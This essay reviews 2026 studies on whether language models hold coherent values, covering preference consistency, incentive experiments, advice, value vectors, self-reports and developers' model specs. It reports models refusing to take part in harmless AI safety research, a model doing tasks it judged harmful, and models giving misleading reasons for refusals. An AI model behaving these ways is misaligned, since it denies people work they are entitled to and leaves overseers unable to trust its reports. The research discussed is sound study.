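A ranking that fits a fixed list of choices well can still predict new choices poorly. Someone who prefers a ten-room museum in her town to a new car park should usually still prefer the museum if it has twenty rooms. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested whether language models are consistent in this way. They took statements from Mazeika and colleagues' list and had a language model write three weaker and three stronger versions of each. They kept 100 of these seven-statement sets after people and another language model had checked them.

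They compared every step with 30 fixed statements, asking about each pair 20 times. Each model faced 3,000 tests, each matching one ladder against one statement, and passed a test only if it never chose a stronger version less often than a weaker one. With reasoning switched off, the standard version of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 passed 41.3%, the smaller Mini 54.1% and the smallest, Nano, 25.3%. With reasoning on, they passed 58.6%, 74.3% and 58.2%. Larger models in this family were not reliably more coherent, and the smallest did better with reasoning than the largest did without it.

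The test is strict: a dip from 50% to 48% at a single step counts as a failure, even if the model's choices otherwise rise as they should. Many people might fail it too. Still, the failures are common enough to suggest that the rarity of cycles in the earlier study made the models' values look more orderly than they are. Models do better when they reason first, and those scores are probably the fairer ones for judging whether a model has a standpoint, because Watson looked for a person's values in what the person would say in a calm and honest moment, not in what they blurted out.

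Models can also change their answers when a question is reworded or repeated. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models and found that the answers varied around a stable centre. They placed the models on the same ten scales as about 95,000 people who had answered the World Values Survey. Most of the models were further from their closest country than any two countries were from each other. About half of a representative group of 21 models varied less in their answers than the people of any country did.

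This makes it hard to dismiss a model's opinions as random. But Zhang and colleagues attribute the narrow range of values to current training practices, which aim to make models stable and controllable. Tightly clustered answers may therefore not reflect a model's own standpoint, since telephone staff given the same script would also answer alike.

The values a model expresses can also depend on the length of its answer. Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, gave small models everyday dilemmas, such as whether a woman should tell the public about her health. They inferred each model's values from the decisions in its short answers, and separately from the order of arguments in its long answers, where they had told it to put its most important arguments first. The two sets of values were only weakly correlated, although training the models to follow instructions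 and suit human preferences strengthened the correlation slightly. The order of arguments is a rough measure of a model's values, but researchers who have measured a preference with one-letter answers still can't assume that it will appear in an essay.

### Offering a model what it prefers

Someone who cares about pandas will often work harder if success would save a few. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether seven language models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5, also work harder for outcomes they prefer. They first measured each model's preferences about saving people of different religions and nationalities, saving animals of different species, and adopting various policies. Rankings fitted to some of the models' choices predicted an average of 94.4% of the choices held back for checking, and at least 88.9% for every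 model and topic.

The models then wrote persuasive essays, grant proposal summaries and technical incident reports, and translated Chinese texts into English. Each model did each task twice as a competition entry, with only the prize changed. If the entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome from the top third of that model's own ranking in one version and from the bottom third in the other. Three language models judged the two entries against each other without seeing the prizes.

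Across 8,400 pairs, the entry written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the comparisons that did not end in a tie, which is indistinguishable from chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage.

This could have happened because the judges couldn't recognise better work, or because the models couldn't produce it. Zhou and Ackerman therefore changed other parts of the prompt and used the same tasks and judging method:

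| First version of the prompt | Second version | Comparisons won by the first |
|---|---|---|
| Prize the model prefers | Prize it ranks low | 51.2% |
| Plain instruction to try as hard as possible | No such instruction | 76.8% |
| Tells the model it is "world-class" | Tells the model it is "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Prize that funds something harmful | No stated prize | 40.5% |

Telling the models to try harder reliably improved their essays in 25 of the 28 combinations, so the models could do better and the judges could detect the improvement. Larger differences in utility between the two prizes did not help. The prospect of saving 1,000 people produced no better work than a competition with no stated prize. Letting the models reason before writing their essays made no difference either.

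The texts show the same pattern. Ackerman's forum post *do llms have desires* reports 59 measurements of the writing, such as length and use of rare words. The instruction to try harder moved 88.1% of them in the direction the judges favoured, while the preferred prizes moved 52.5% in that direction, about what chance would produce.

One reader of the post objected that the models could probably tell the competition was made up. Ackerman replied that the harmful prizes appeared in the same prompts and did affect the writing, and that the models' reasoning rarely showed suspicion. This reply is good but incomplete, because developers train models to avoid helping with harm, and a model might apply that training even to a scenario it thinks is fictional.

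Another reader suggested that training pushes models so strongly towards high quality that their preferences no longer affect it. Ackerman pointed out that the models still had room to improve. That doesn't rule out their preferences influencing them in other ways, since a conscientious translator may prefer one charity to another and still translate equally well for both.

The experiment is strong evidence that these preferences do not work as incentives for better writing. Preferences that developers probably never intended had no detectable effect on the work overall, while harms that developers had probably trained the models to avoid did have one. This makes it harder to read the results as evidence that the models have a standpoint of their own. The policies may be an exception, because the preferred prize won more often when the gap between two prizes was widest. Ackerman thinks the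 models were writing worse for policies they ranked very low. If so, a model's dislikes may affect its work more than its likes do.

### Advice, refusals and games

A preference may show up more easily when a model gives advice. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) measured how five leading models ranked 72 possible recipients of donations. In separate conversations, a simulated user asked the models which of two recipients to give money to. The prompt didn't tell the models to follow their own preferences, but their recommendations matched their rankings almost perfectly, with correlations between 0.94 and 0.98, where 1 means the same order.

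This is less surprising than it sounds, because "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I donate to?" are very similar questions. The experimenters had also told the models that they understood the decision was subjective, which may have encouraged the models to give an opinion. The refusals are better evidence, because nobody had asked the models to express a preference by refusing, yet all five refused more often when a question involved recipients they ranked low.

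Slama and colleagues also gave the models yes-or-no questions about short passages, telling them that correct answers would earn money for a named recipient. Two models did slightly better for recipients they preferred. In one case, accuracy rose from 88.9% for the least preferred to 89.5% for the most preferred. Another model showed the opposite pattern, and the other two showed no clear effect. On longer tasks that required tools, no model did significantly better for recipients it preferred, though there were too few trials to rule out a small effect. Slama and colleagues think the preferences they found probably reflect associations in the training data rather than the deliberate pursuit of a goal. They kept the models' reasoning to a minimum, so the experiment shows little about what the models would do after thinking a request over.

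Games are another way to compare models' answers with their actions. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) fits preferences to models' answers, then uses them to predict the models' choices in the final round of several games, when they have no later moves to plan for. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the models themselves would end up with, so a model's answers about money were a poor guide to how it would play for money.

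Models sometimes refuse an objective in realistic work. Souly, Kirk and colleagues, in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while acting as coding assistants in an AI laboratory. They found no confirmed sabotage, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused to take part in the research, citing concerns about the tasks. The models' assessments, or whatever produced them, affected whether the work got done. Their developer probably did not want them to refuse safety research, either. But a habit of caution that is useful with dangerous requests might simply have spread to harmless ones, much as Langosco and colleagues' agents kept collecting keys they no longer needed.

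At other times a model acts against its own judgement. According to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, the UK AI Security Institute reported in October 2026 that a model often did things it judged harmful when asked about them separately. People do this too, but it means that a model's correct answer to a moral question is weak evidence of what it will do when it has a task to finish.

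### Values from training and values from a prompt

A model will defend tradition if told to answer as someone who values tradition. An actor could do the same without caring about tradition. If a model used the same internal processes to play this role and to give its usual opinions, we would have less reason to regard its usual opinions as more its own than those it gives in the role.

In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) compared the internal activity of several open models, including versions of Qwen and Llama, when they expressed a value with and without being told to. They used ten values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, such as benevolence, power and conformity. For each value, they averaged the model's internal activity over answers that expressed it and over answers that didn't, then subtracted one average from the other. The result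 is a direction in the model's internal activity, called a value vector. They calculated one vector from answers to ordinary questions and another from answers given after an instruction to prioritise the value.

The model expressed the value more strongly when the experimenters added either vector to its activity. The two vectors partly overlapped, so to find what was distinctive about one, the experimenters subtracted the part of it that pointed in the same direction as the other. In two dimensions, for example, if the trained-in vector were (4, 3) and the prompted vector were (5, 0), the part of the first that lies along the second would be (4, 0), and subtracting it would leave (0, 3). The calculation is the same in real models, which have thousands of dimensions.

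The part found only in the trained-in vector made answers more varied, while the part found only in the prompted vector made models follow instructions more closely, even in unrelated tasks such as translation. A prompted value therefore seems to bring more obedience than a trained-in one. This gives some support to the idea that values from training belong to a model in a way that a role it plays for one conversation does not. But Han and colleagues call a value "intrinsic" if the model expresses it without being told to, and by that definition the CoinRun agent's tendency to run to the right was also intrinsic.

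### What models can report about themselves

The simplest way to find out whether a model endorses a goal would be to ask it, if its reports were reliable. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) gives some evidence that these reports are informative. The experimenters asked models to rate their motivation to do various tasks, one at a time. In separate sessions, the models chose between two tasks and then had to do their choice. When a model chose the same task from a pair twice, it had rated that task 12 points higher than the other on average. When it switched between the two, its ratings of them did not differ significantly.

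In the discussion of Zhou and Ackerman's experiment, Ackerman suggested that a model's rating of how much it would like a task is arguably a prediction of how well it would perform, so these reports may not be about motivation. A student who says she would enjoy the algebra question may only mean that she can answer it. That would show a kind of self-knowledge, but not that she thinks algebra is worth doing.

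Other self-reports are misleading. Mazeika and colleagues note that GPT-4o may deny valuing one country's people above another's when asked directly, even though its choices imply that it does. In Slama and colleagues' reading task, models sometimes said they were refusing because answering would be cheating, but the pattern of refusals suggested that the real reason was who would receive the money. People make similar mistakes about themselves. A manager who keeps rejecting applicants from one town may sincerely blame their spelling, but her colleagues will learn more from the list of people she has rejected than from her explanation.

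### When the developer supplies the reasons

Developers increasingly try to teach models the reasons for their values as well as the values. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), OpenAI reorganised the document around five values to explain why a model should behave that way. OpenAI is also exploring training methods to help models understand the principles. It says its current models do not yet fully follow the document, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

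The most basic of the five values is faithfulness to human intent. A model should work out what people want and care about, not just follow their words. For example, if someone asks for help comparing job offers, the model may take into account an earlier remark about wanting predictable hours, as long as it states this assumption and lets the person correct it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that a model should also check with a user who might not endorse a request on reflection. A model that did this would be evaluating an objective, but by what the user would want, much like the robot that serves Ann. It would do so within limits that OpenAI sets.

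Anthropic has a comparable document, a constitution for its Claude models. Mowshowitz describes the Model Spec as a set of principles and rules for action, and contrasts it with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue. He also regrets that OpenAI cut passages about loving humanity and being curious, which it classed as guidance on style. The contrast matters most in unforeseen situations, where Sarma thinks lists of rules stop giving guidance. A model with a settled character would still have that character to guide it.

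A model trained on such a document may well write that it shares the document's values. That endorsement could be the model's own, just as values from an upbringing can be a person's own, but the model's statement is weak evidence that the endorsement is genuine.

Training can make a model's statements of agreement with its principles more common but much less informative about whether it has really assessed them. For example, if models that had really assessed the principles produced such a statement 60% of the time before training, and models that had only learned the words did so 20% of the time, the statement would favour real assessment by 3 to 1. If training raised those figures to 99% and 98%, the statement would favour real assessment by only 99 to 98, which is almost no evidence.

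An objection to the document would be better evidence than an endorsement, because training would have discouraged the objection. But developers may also reward thoughtful criticism, and a model can then learn to add a reservation to every endorsement. That would make an objection weaker evidence.

A more useful experiment would vary the quality of the reasons. Højmark and colleagues have trained copies of a model on invented documents to change what it believes. Experimenters could similarly train one copy on sound reasons for a principle and another on reasons that contradict each other, using documents of the same length and tone. If both copies endorsed the principle equally firmly, their endorsement would probably reflect only what they had read. If the second copy pointed out the contradiction and relied on the principle less, its endorsement would depend at least partly on whether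 the reasons were good.

The experimenters would then need to check what the model does. Suppose they train it never to touch a customer's files without permission, and explain that customers lose work when software makes changes they didn't ask for. Later, during an unrelated job, the model notices that a faulty backup program is about to overwrite a customer's only copy of a report. Both a model that had learned only the rule and one that cared about the reason for it would leave the file alone, but only the second would interrupt its job to warn the customer.
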